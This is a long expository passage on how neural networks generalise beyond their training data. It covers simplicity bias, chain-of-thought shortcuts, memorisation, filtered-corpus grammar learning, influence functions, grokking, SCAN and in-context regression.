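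Few prompts have a probability of exactly zero for a large language model, but very rare prompts cause nearly the same problem because they barely affect the average loss. If a model gives the right word a probability of 1% instead of 99% on one prediction in a billion, its average loss rises by less than five billionths. Reizinger and colleagues proved a result of this kind for in-context learning. They took an idealised model that can learn from examples in its prompt and constructed a second model whose predictions are, on average, as close to the first model's as one likes, but which gives the wrong answer to long prompts made of examples.

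The proof shows that such a model exists, but not that training would produce one. The transformer's 43.7% is evidence that training can favour a useful continuation even when others would give the same loss. But low test loss can't explain that success, so anyone who expects a model to do well on such prompts has to base that expectation on its inductive bias.

### When the simplest rule is the wrong one

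A bias towards simplicity can lead to the wrong rule. Suppose the task is to recognise strings made of some 0s followed by equally many 1s, and the training data contain every string of up to four digits. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. Yang and colleagues point out that a list of these two strings can be shorter than a general procedure for comparing the two halves. A learner that always picks the shortest rule would then pick the list and wrongly reject 000111.

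*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a very simple solution to a problem that has resisted engineers for decades is probably a shortcut. If a very small network does well on a dataset for such a problem, that suggests the dataset can be solved with shortcuts.

Yang and colleagues found the same problem in chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They trained small transformers to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. In the chain-of-thought version, every step stays in one growing text that the model can read. In the recursive version, the model solves each subproblem in a fresh context and passes back only the answer, so when it squares 4, it cannot see the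 rest of the expression.

A chain-of-thought transformer can ignore the irrelevant text and imitate the recursive one without being much larger. Given enough data, the two do about equally well on new expressions from the training distribution. But the full text also contains more shortcuts that a model can learn. In one experiment, a value from deep inside the calculation always matched the final answer during training. When the researchers removed this coincidence, the chain-of-thought model was right only 7.0% of the time and copied that value 92.7% of the time. The recursive model, whose context never contained the value, was right 87.3% of the time.

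They also proved that certain shortcuts must fail. If the chain-of-thought model finds a rule that fits the training data and is shorter than any fitting rule that uses the subproblem alone, that rule must give a different answer to at least one training subproblem when the subproblem appears by itself. Otherwise it would also work as a rule for the subproblem alone, and so couldn't be shorter than every such rule.

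Conversely, a model that reads only the subproblem and answers it correctly in training will answer it correctly in any surroundings. This helps with long calculations, many of which consist of familiar steps. On calculations between 2 and 2.5 times the training limit, the recursive model was right 98.6% of the time and the chain-of-thought model 10.6%, about the same as guessing a digit. Beyond five times the limit, the recursive model's accuracy fell to 76.4% because some subproblems were longer than those in training, and the guarantee doesn't cover new subproblems.

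These results qualify Wilson's view that hard restrictions on a model are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. He has good evidence that networks can learn some symmetries without such restrictions. For example, trained vision transformers can respond more consistently to shifted pictures than convolutional networks, which are designed for this consistency. But a soft preference for simplicity helps only to the extent that the simplest rule fitting the training data matches the intended one. Excluding the wrong rules can work better outside the training distribution, as it did for Wei's adding network, which used only neighbouring digits at each step.

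The restriction also has to hide only text the model doesn't need. Yang and colleagues knew where each subproblem began and ended, and marked this in the training data. They also knew that each subproblem's answer didn't depend on anything outside it. In ordinary conversation, the meaning of a sentence often depends on text several paragraphs earlier, so hiding that text would remove information the model needs.

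### Rare examples and the long tail

Some gaps in the data arise because many kinds of example are rare, which is a separate problem from choosing between rules. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) considers data made up of many small groups, such as pictures of different bird species taken from different angles. A few groups are common and very many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail, so any training set will contain groups with only one example.

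Suppose a training set has n examples and one of them is the only member of its group. If the group makes up about 1/n of all data, more members will probably appear later, and memorising the example's label will help to classify them. If the example is an outlier, memorising its label is useless but does little harm. The learning algorithm can't distinguish the two cases, so the best policy is to memorise the label in both.

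Feldman defines memorisation by comparing two training runs. Take the probability that the trained model labels an example correctly, and subtract the probability that it would do so if that example had been left out of training. A large difference, such as 0.5 or more, means that the model has memorised the label. He then proved that

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (number of one-off examples the model gets wrong)

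where τ is the average frequency of an item, given that it appeared exactly once in training.

His numerical example has 50,000 items and 50,000 draws. The second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the draws are items that appear once, and τ is 0.47/n. Ignoring all of these examples would therefore lower accuracy by about 8 percentage points, or 7 if there are ten equally common labels and one in ten guesses is correct. The lowest possible error is about 15%.

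That 15% comes from items that never appeared at all. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next draw will be new:

chance of a new item ≈ (number of items seen exactly once) / (number of draws)

If 200 items appeared exactly once in 1,000 draws, the chance that the next draw is an unseen item is about 20%. This is because any of the 1,000 draws is equally likely to have come last, and the last draw would have been new only if it was one of those 200. In Feldman's example, about 17% of new cases involve unseen items. Guessing among ten labels is wrong nine times in ten, so guessing on these items gives an error of about 15% across all new cases.

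The estimate measures how often new items arrive, not how hard they are. In Feldman's basic model, the learner can infer nothing about one item's label from another's, as with the capitals of countries. A new sum is also an unseen item, but a network that has learned to add can get it right. The 15% limit therefore applies to data without shared structure. The estimate also assumes that the next case comes from the same source as the earlier ones.

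For real pictures, Feldman has to assume that memorising one member of a group helps with the others, which he considers likely for deep networks but doesn't prove. In later experiments, he and Chiyuan Zhang removed memorised pictures from the training data and found that accuracy fell significantly. They also found test pictures that a network tended to get wrong only when one similar training picture was missing. Further support comes from training methods that limit memorisation to protect privacy. One such method reached 82.7% accuracy on pictures of house numbers, compared with 92.8% for the same model without the protection.

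*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far Feldman's theory extends to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations, which would make memorisation and generalisation less opposed than they seem.

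### What "it only interpolates" could mean

People who doubt that neural networks generalise often say that the networks only interpolate, meaning that they fill in gaps between training examples. A common definition of interpolation uses the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. For points on a line, the hull runs from the lowest to the highest. For points on a page, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Predicting at a new point counts as interpolation if the point is inside the hull and as extrapolation if it is outside.

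*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that networks almost always extrapolate by this definition. A point lies outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training point in any direction. A black-and-white picture with 28 rows and 28 columns of dots is a point with 784 coordinates, one for the brightness of each dot. With hundreds of coordinates, there are so many directions that nearly every new point is more extreme than all the training points in at least one of them.

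Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless there are more than roughly 2^(d/2)/d training points, which is about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions. Real pictures aren't spread evenly through a ball, so they also tested three standard image collections. As they used more of each picture, the share of test pictures inside the hull fell towards zero, long before they were using the whole picture. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) likewise notes that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when test and training cases come from the same distribution.

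Networks classify many of these pictures correctly, so they don't necessarily fail outside the hull. The definition also groups very different cases together. If each digit of Marcus's binary numbers is treated as a coordinate, every number missing from the training data is outside the hull, because no list of 0s and 1s is a weighted average of other such lists. When training covers only some of the even numbers, a missing even number and an odd number both count as extrapolation, although only the odd number ends in a digit that never appeared in that position during training.

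The definition can also be applied to a network's internal activity instead of the raw picture, but the answer then depends on which network and which internal values one uses. Balestriero and colleagues tried this with a network trained on photographs. Using 10 of its 512 internal values, at least 90% of test pictures were inside the hull, but with 30 values the share was 14% or less. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) examined the last hidden layer of several typical networks and found most test cases inside the hull, but also found that closeness to the training data was a better guide to accuracy than being inside it.

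Defining interpolation by how close new cases are to old ones is more promising, but Dietterich points out that a suitable representation makes old and new cases look alike. If using a rule therefore counts as interpolation, saying that a network "only interpolates" no longer describes a limit on what it can do. To describe one, a critic would have to specify the representation and the distance measure in advance, then show that networks fail on distant cases.

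## Models trained on child-sized or filtered data

Researchers can delete the sentences that contain a particular pattern from the training data, train a new model on the rest, and test whether it learns the pattern anyway. Most tests use minimal pairs, which are pairs of nearly identical sentences in which only one is grammatical, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

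If a network learns a pattern from filtered data, the remaining data contain enough information for a general-purpose network to learn it. This doesn't show that children learn the pattern the same way, because a child with innate grammar might never need that information. If the network fails, the evidence is weaker, since a different network might have learned the pattern from the same data.

### Early failures with questions

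In 2018 and 2020, Thomas McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen trained networks to turn statements into questions. Ordinary networks generally failed to learn Chomsky's main-clause rule, while networks with a built-in tree structure did better. Other researchers found that models trained on huge amounts of web text handled such questions well. But neither that text nor the artificial sentences used in the 2020 study resemble what a child hears.

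In *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues trained ten transformers and ten LSTMs on 9.6 million words of real speech to children, taken from a collection of transcripts called CHILDES. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word while updating an internal summary. Both kinds of network predicted new speech better than a table of word counts did.

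The networks then had to choose among six versions of a question based on "The dog who has seen a boy did try". The correct version, "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?", was their second-rarest choice. The most common was "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which takes its first word from the wrong clause. After further training on 10,870 statements paired with their questions, the networks still did not learn to take the first word from the main clause.

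The same networks usually scored above 90% on other grammatical patterns, so they had learned much of English grammar. Choosing among six sentences is also harder than choosing between two. Still, the networks captured the surface statistics of the speech well and favoured the wrong rule. The speech contained little evidence against that rule, because sentences in CHILDES average five words, which leaves little room for one clause inside another.

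### Removing the direct evidence

*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* extends the test to four patterns, with a set of minimal pairs called PoSH-Bench:

- **Questions.** "Will the man who the boy did see leave?" is grammatical, and "Did the man who the boy see will leave?" is not.
- **Islands.** These are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot move out of. English allows "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" but not "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
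- **Binding.** "The boy said the girl likes herself" is grammatical, but with "himself" it is not.
- **"Wanna".** People say "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?" In the full form, "Who do you want to laugh?", the person laughing belongs between "want" and "to", which blocks the contraction.

The researchers built training sets of 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. Estimates of how many words a child hears by the age of five range from 6 to 60 million. About three quarters of the text in the three smaller sets was transcribed speech, and the rest was simple writing, such as short stories.

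The researchers could identify direct evidence for only two of the patterns. For questions, they deleted every question with a relative clause attached to its subject, which removed 0.22% of all sentences. For binding, they deleted every sentence in which at least two nouns or pronouns came before a word ending in "-self" or "-selves", which removed another 0.067%. They kept sentences like "She hurt herself" because these don't help a learner choose between rules. They then read 1,000 of the remaining candidate sentences for each pattern and found no missed questions and six missed cases of binding. For comparison, they trained models on data that kept the direct evidence at its natural rate.

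The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got right. The last column shows the results for a table of word counts like Feng and Frank's.

| Pattern | Transformer, 10M words, evidence removed | Transformer, 50M words, evidence removed | Transformer, 50M words, evidence kept | Word counts, 50M words, evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.2 | 76.2 | 61.4 |
| Questions | 55.7 | 53.8 | 54.1 | 56.9 |
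| Binding | 52.8 | 65.1 | 62.1 | 43.1 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 84.9 | 75.2 | 74.6 |

The transformers beat chance on all four patterns after training on only 10 million words. For two patterns, this is poor evidence that they learned structure, because the word-count model did slightly better on questions and, with 10 million words, almost matched them on "wanna" (77.4%). The results on islands and binding are better evidence, because the word-count model did worse on islands and fell below chance on binding.

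Even there, the averages hide large differences between sentence types. With 50 million words and no direct evidence, the transformers got 80% of pairs like "The boy said the girl likes herself" right. They got only 50% right on pairs like "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself", where the learner has to work out that "himself" goes with "dad", not "girl". They did well on some types of island but scored 42% on another. They seem to have learned parts of each pattern instead of one general rule.

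Keeping the direct evidence in the training data did not consistently improve scores. The "wanna" scores were higher without it, perhaps because deleting other questions made "wanna" a larger share of the remaining questions. Direct evidence naturally makes up only two or three sentences in a thousand, so this result doesn't show that it is useless.

More data helped with most patterns but not with questions, on which the transformers scored 52% after 100 million words. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with the same design and 40 gigabytes of training text, scored 79%. In earlier studies, children's accuracy on such questions rose from 38% before about age four and a half to 80% by age six. Those children had to speak or act out sentences, so their scores are not directly comparable with the models'. Still, for most patterns, children appear to learn more from each million words.

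Built-in biases did not reliably close this gap. The researchers tested three, using 10 million words of training data. They trained one model on nested brackets before any English, tied another's attention to the grammatical structure of each sentence, and made a third focus on recent words early in training to imitate a child's limited working memory. The model with grammar-based attention did best on broader tests of grammar. On PoSH-Bench, it had a small advantage on questions and binding but none on islands, where combining bracket training with the early focus on recent words worked better. Other versions of these biases might do more, since the researchers tried only one set-up for each.

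### Rare phrases

In 2024, Abhinav Patil and colleagues turned filtering into a general method called filtered-corpus training. They removed the direct evidence for 15 patterns, one pattern at a time, from about 80 million words of Wikipedia. One filtered corpus contained no subjects with a prepositional phrase attached, such as "the keys to the cabinet". *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes the effect of filtering on the models' judgements of grammar as "quite low". However, three of the 15 filters deleted a construction only when it contained words from the test, so the models were still trained on the construction with other words.

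*Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) examines a single odd construction in more detail. English speakers can say "a beautiful five days", although normally "a" goes with a singular noun and a number comes before the adjective. The construction appeared 2,448 times in a corpus of 100 million words, or in about one of every 5,000 utterances.

A model was right only if it preferred the correct phrase to all four altered versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Ranking the five versions at random would succeed 20% of the time, though Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25% by treating the four comparisons as independent. Models trained on the full corpus were right about 70% of the time, compared with 47% for models that had never seen the construction. Models that counted sequences of two or four words scored zero,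 so simple word counts can't explain this result.

Misra and Mahowald then replaced every example with an impossible word order, such as "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this corpus scored about 43% on the real order, which they had not seen, and 37% on the impossible one. Something else in English must have favoured the real order.

Related constructions seemed to help models generalise to unseen phrases like "a beautiful five days". One was "a few days is all we need", which also treats a plural length of time as a single thing. Removing such sentences from the training data made the unseen phrases 36.5% less likely on average, and removing the same amount of other text did not explain the drop. Models that saw the "a beautiful five days" construction with many different adjectives, numbers and nouns also generalised better than models that saw a few examples repeated.

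This is good evidence that a network can build a rare pattern from more common ones. Direct examples also help, since a few thousand of them raised accuracy by 23 percentage points.

### Invented words

Networks do much worse when they have to work out how a new word behaves. In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) added sentences containing invented words to 16 million words of Wikipedia text. For example, a model might have to prefer "wug has devoted herself" to "wug has devoted himself". Its training data could contain that very sentence, a sentence of the same form such as "wug is painting herself", or a less direct clue such as "wug judges her work". Each type of evidence appeared up to 100 times.

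Training on the test sentence itself generally helped. The models learned from sentences of the same form with different words for only about half of the seven patterns, and they rarely learned from less direct clues. In one case, more examples made them worse. The sentence "every lion hunts what no prey can wug" shows that "wug" takes an object, but the object, "what", comes before the verb. The more sentences like this the models were trained on, the less likely they were to predict an object after "wug", apparently because they had learned what usually follows the word rather than its grammatical role.

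Part of the failure came from the invented words, which were arbitrary symbols with no recognisable parts or plural endings. Oba and colleagues also tested made-up words that looked like English and took "-s" in the plural. The models had already learned that "-s" marks a plural, and they scored between 81% and 91% on three kinds of agreement before seeing any of these words.

The models were also small, and the task differs from the one Misra and Mahowald set. "A beautiful five days" is a new arrangement of words whose use the model has learned from thousands of other sentences, whereas a model must learn everything about "wug" from a handful of sentences. Elman's network, too, had seen "boy" in many other positions.

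### Finding the indirect evidence

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which related constructions might matter. It would be more systematic to remove each sentence in the corpus in turn, retrain the model and measure the difference, but that would take millions of training runs. Influence functions estimate the difference without retraining.

The calculation starts with a number, f, that measures the behaviour of interest, such as the model's loss on a set of minimal pairs. A second quantity, g, lists how fast the loss on one training sentence changes as each weight changes. In a fully trained model, these slopes cancel out across all the training sentences. Removing one sentence breaks this cancellation, so the weights move to new values at which the remaining slopes cancel.

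How far they move depends on H, a table of numbers describing how sharply the average training loss curves around the current weights. A sharper curve means a smaller move. Multiplying the move by q, a list of how fast f changes with each weight, gives the effect on behaviour. With N training sentences, the formula is:

change in f if the sentence is removed ≈ (1/N) × qᵀ H⁻¹ g

H⁻¹ is the inverse of H, and multiplying by qᵀ means multiplying each entry of q by the matching entry of the result and adding up the products. If f is a loss, a positive answer means that the sentence was helping.

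For example, a model might have one weight, w, and a loss of ½(w − x)² on each training number x. After training on 1, 2, 3 and 6, w settles at their average, 3. For the number 6, g is 3 − 6 = −3, and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing 6 will move w by −3/4, to 2.25. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 actually gives 2. The estimate is rough with four training numbers, but with 1,000 its error is 0.1% of the actual move.

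H has a row and a column for every weight, so researchers can only approximate it for language models with millions of weights. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the loss, which it rarely does. Researchers therefore need to check the scores by retraining.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, did this for Patil's 15 patterns. They trained five models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each pattern, they set the direct evidence aside and picked the 60,000 other sentences with the highest influence scores, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained each model from the same starting weights without those sentences. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences with the same lengths and similarly common words.

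Removing the high-scoring sentences reduced accuracy more for every pattern in every model. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Dai and colleagues chose the sentences using one set of minimal pairs and measured the drop in accuracy using another, so the result isn't circular. The sentences mainly helped with their own pattern. Removing a pattern's own set lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 for other patterns.

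The influential sentences often shared part of the pattern's structure. In one test pair, patients "who can sell some couch" investigate either "themselves" or "itself". A high-scoring training sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a plural subject and "themselves" but no relative clause between them. Dai and colleagues could compare structure for 11 patterns. Across these, the influential sentences met the structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random ones.

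But their definition of indirect evidence is broad. For the pattern that requires "this sketch" instead of "this sketches", a high-scoring sentence was "It is not positioned to compete with those products". Most people would call that a direct example, but it counts as indirect only because "products" is not one of the nouns in the test. The largest drops also tended to come from patterns that the models had barely learned. On one kind of question, they scored 31% even before any removal.

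Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence scores identify the training sentences that mattered. They trained one model on the full data and another on data from which they had tried to remove every sentence containing a given pattern. The removed sentences had evidently mattered for the test pairs that only the full model got right, so for those pairs they counted how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set. The table shows their results for models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with the best of three ways of approximating H.

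| Pattern | Accuracy with all data | Accuracy with pattern removed | Top ten sentences that contain the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy hurt himself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| "I'm not playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% |
| "There are few cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| "Which girls ran?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% |

The scores were informative but missed a lot. An ordinary keyword search did better on "himself" and similar words, finding relevant sentences every time. But many of the other high-scoring sentences were related to the pattern. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Dai's retraining experiment confirms that the 60,000 sentences matter as a group, even if the score for any one sentence is unreliable.

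The accuracy figures are harder to reconcile with Patil's small effects. Without the relevant sentences, accuracy on three of the four patterns fell to about chance or below. One likely reason is that Sindlinger and colleagues removed more. The PoSH-Bench filter left in sentences like "She hurt herself", from which a model can at least learn that "herself" goes with "she". Another reason may be scale. With 68 million tokens, the full model scored only 58% on "himself" and similar words, so there was little accuracy for filtering to reduce. Small experiments may therefore underestimate how much larger models rely on direct examples, although Sindlinger and colleagues trained only one model of each kind.

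The pattern was different for isolated facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland. Sindlinger and colleagues removed all the sentences they could find that mentioned both the city and the country, and often those that mentioned only one. Accuracy on facts with enough support in Wikipedia fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. A model can sometimes guess a capital because the city's name is common, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it learned the fact from a sentence stating it.

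### Learning words from one child's video

Children also see what people are talking about, which text-only experiments leave out. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues published a study in *Science* that used recordings from a head-mounted camera. One child, known as S, wore it for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 30 months. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) gives the total as 194 hours, which is about 2% of a child's waking time over two years, assuming 12 waking hours a day. Vong and colleagues used 61 hours that had transcripts.

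Their system has two networks. One turns a video frame into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for something an adult said at that moment. The first network learned to process images from the child's own video, without any labels. Training then makes the two lists similar when the frame and the words belong together and different when they don't. For one frame in a batch, the loss is:

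loss = −log [ exp(v · u / τ) / sum of exp(v · uⱼ / τ) over all utterances j in the batch ]

In this formula, v is the frame, u is the words spoken with it, and uⱼ is each utterance in turn. The dot measures similarity, and τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. A frame showing a ball may come with "shall we roll the ball to Daddy?", which doesn't show which word names the object. Over many such moments, "ball" appears with balls more consistently than the other words do, and the network can use that regularity.

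The researchers tested the system by giving it a word and four pictures to choose from, so guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, describe its performance as high on 22 categories of familiar objects and places in the child's recordings and modest on 64 categories from outside the training distribution. The system therefore did best on new pictures from a familiar home, which differ only mildly from its training data.

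The original study also relied on a single child. Vong and Lake used automatic transcription to extend it to about 500 hours of video from three children, with 266,000 utterances, and trained separate networks on each child's data. Networks learned which words go with which objects from all three sets of recordings, though how well they learned varied by child. Replacing the simple language network with a small transformer made only a modest difference.

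This experiment limits the amount and range of the data, but it doesn't remove direct evidence of what words mean. Adults often name an object while it is in view, and the tests cover common, visible things such as balls, shoes and kitchens. The networks also received speech already divided into written words, whereas a child has to find the words in a stream of sound.

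## Small networks trained on artificial tasks

In an artificial task, the experimenter writes the rule and generates every example, so they know exactly what the network was trained on. Filtering real speech can't give this certainty, because a filter can always miss a sentence.

### Adding on a circle

Researchers have studied the addition table more closely than any other artificial task. Nanda and colleagues found from their network's weights that it adds by rotation. On a clock with 113 hours, adding 60 and 70 means turning the hand 60/113 of a circle and then another 70/113. That makes one full turn plus 17/113, so the hand stops at 17, the correct sum modulo 113.

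The network represents a position on the circle by its cosine and sine, and calculates in three steps:

1. It converts the first number, a, into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a fixed angle, and does the same for the second number, b.
2. It finds the position of the sum with two standard identities: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
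3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With a single clock whose hand moves one hour per unit, the right answer, 17, would score 1 and its neighbours, 16 and 18, would score 0.998. The network separates them by using five clocks, whose hands move 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 hours per unit. The right answer gets the top score on all five, but the other answers' scores vary from clock to clock. If the five clocks count equally, 17 scores 5 in total, while 16 and 18 each score about −2.

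The circular patterns in the weights could have been a by-product, so Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network uses them by removing parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five circles' contributions to the output made the predictions much worse, while removing everything except those five contributions improved the predictions, cutting the loss by 70%. The network therefore uses the circles to produce its answers, which it must do to count as having learned the structure.

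The same kind of removal showed that the procedure developed gradually. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised, and its answers on the training pairs did not depend on the five clocks. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, those answers came to depend on the clocks more and more, although performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. The network then lost its memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only at that point.

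Nanda and colleagues attribute the loss of the stored answers to weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Storing thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than the circular procedure does, so weight decay favours the procedure. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar restraint. But weight decay is not always necessary. In the most striking run by Power and colleagues, a network trained without it learned half of a division table in under 1,000 steps and needed nearly a million to get the other half right. Weight decay still helped on another table, where it more than halved the data a network needed, compared with most other methods.

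The amount of data mainly affected how long generalisation took. Power and colleagues trained networks on a table of ways to rearrange five objects. When training covered 25–30% of the table, each percentage point less data increased the typical time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, cutting coverage from 30% to 25% makes generalisation take five to eight times as long, but the network still reaches 100% accuracy. Within this range, extra computation can make up for missing examples. Nanda and colleagues found that, with plenty of data, performance on seen and unseen pairs improved together, with no delay.

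Later work found both the delay and the circles in other networks. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tables. They attribute the delay to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can lead networks to learn a different mechanism for the same table.

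All these networks generalise to new combinations of symbols that appeared in their training data. A 114th number would have no position on any of the circles, for the same reason that Marcus's network could not copy a final 1.

### A new verb

*Generalization without systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) used SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands, to test networks on new combinations. A network has to turn each command into a series of actions, so "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of recurrent networks, which read a command word by word.

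The best network trained on a random 80% of the commands got 99.8% of the rest right. Even training on 4% of the commands, or about 840, was enough to get 93% right. When the training data instead contained every command without "jump", plus "jump" by itself, the best network got 1.2% of the longer "jump" commands right.

"Turn left" was much easier, and networks that saw this command only by itself in training reached 90.3% on its combinations. The action of turning left also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so the networks had been trained to produce it among other actions, whereas they had produced JUMP only alone. Inside one network, the representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", with similarities of 0.73 and 0.65 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The nearest command to "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15. Elman's network had been trained on "boy"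 in many positions, but here almost nothing connected "jump" with the other verbs.

Lake and Baroni then added a few combined commands, such as "jump twice", to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining combinations rose to 38.3% with 8 different combinations in training, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. Since "jump" stayed at about 10% of all training presentations, the gain came from the greater variety of combinations.

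Repeating one sentence more often did not help a network use a new word in other sentences. In a small English–French translation experiment, the training data included "I am daxy" 1,000 times, but the network correctly translated only one of eight new sentences containing "daxy". The result was the same with 100 repetitions. The network correctly translated all eight of the corresponding sentences with "tired", which appeared in 80 different constructions in the training data.

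Some errors show that a network can score highly without having learned the rule. A network with 90% accuracy on "turn left" commands could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". It is hard to imagine a person understanding the first command but not the second.

### Training on many small languages

Six years later, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) solved the "jump" problem by changing the training. A standard transformer with ordinary training got 99.27% of the "jump" commands wrong. With the paper's method, called meta-learning for compositionality, the error rate was 0.22%.

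In the main version of this method, the network trains on 100,000 short episodes, each with its own randomly generated language. In one language, "dax" might mean a red circle, "wif" a green one, and "fep" "repeat the previous item three times". The prompt contains examples such as "dax fep" with its answer, RED RED RED, and the network must answer "wif fep". In the next episode, the words mean something else. For SCAN, Lake and Baroni used a simpler version that only shuffled the meanings of existing words between episodes.

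Changing the words' meanings during training makes memorising them useless. In ordinary training "walk" always means WALK, so a network can lower its loss by learning separately what to do with "walk", "walk twice" and so on, which doesn't help it with "jump". If the meanings keep changing, the network can succeed only by reading each word's meaning from the prompt and then combining meanings in a way that works for any word. This method is close to the kind of rule Marcus described, which applies to any value of a variable.

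Lake and Baroni also gave one of the invented languages to 25 people, who answered 80.7% of the questions correctly. The network averaged 82.4%, though Lake and Baroni had also trained it to make human-like mistakes. Its best run answered every question correctly when it always chose its most probable answer.

This is strong evidence that a network can be systematic without a built-in symbol system. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that the network's design still doesn't guarantee systematicity, since the same transformer failed after ordinary training. Even after the special training, the network failed on every SCAN command that required a longer action sequence than those in training. Lake and Baroni conclude that their method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the question is new. Whoever designs the training therefore still has to anticipate the kind of novelty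 the network will face.

### How many tasks are enough

The network in that study learned each language from its prompt, which is called in-context learning. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) measured how many tasks a network must train on before it can learn new ones this way. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers. An example consisted of eight input numbers and one output, which was the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its matching hidden number, plus random noise. After up to 16 examples, the network had to predict the output for a new input.

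A network could do this by remembering the training lists and working out which of them the prompt probably came from. The best way to do so is to average the remembered lists, giving each one a weight proportional to

exp(−E / 2σ²)

where E is the sum of the list's squared errors on the examples in the prompt and σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.25. A list with E = 1 then gets about 55 times the weight of a list with E = 3. This works well on the training tasks but badly on a list unlike any of them.

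Alternatively, the network could fit a new list to the examples. The best method for this, ridge regression, picks the list that minimises

E + σ² × (sum of the squares of the numbers in the list)

which works for lists the network has never met. During training, however, remembering gives a lower loss, because every prompt comes from one of the training lists.

With up to 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved as if it remembered them and did badly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression. The turning point was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Just below it, training on more examples of the same tasks moved the predictions away from ridge regression and made them worse on new tasks. Above it, more examples improved the predictions on new tasks, though the training loss got somewhat worse. More data can therefore help or hurt generalisation,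 depending on how varied the data are.

An inductive bias must explain why the network learned the more general method, because the training loss can't. Weight decay lowered the number of tasks needed, which fits the grokking results, though it also made the predictions less accurate. Each time the hidden list doubled in length, from 8 numbers to 16 and then to 32, the number of tasks needed roughly doubled too. The range of possible lists grows exponentially with length, so covering that range in training can't explain the network's success.

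Each new task was still a weighted sum with hidden numbers drawn from the same distribution, although Raventós and colleagues call the new tasks "fundamentally new". In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) tested functions of a different kind. They trained a transformer on prompts containing points from either a straight line or a sine wave. It could identify which kind a new prompt contained and predict the next point well. When the points came from the sum of a line and a wave, and both contributed substantially, its predictions became erratic. It also failed on waves with frequencies far outside the usual training range.

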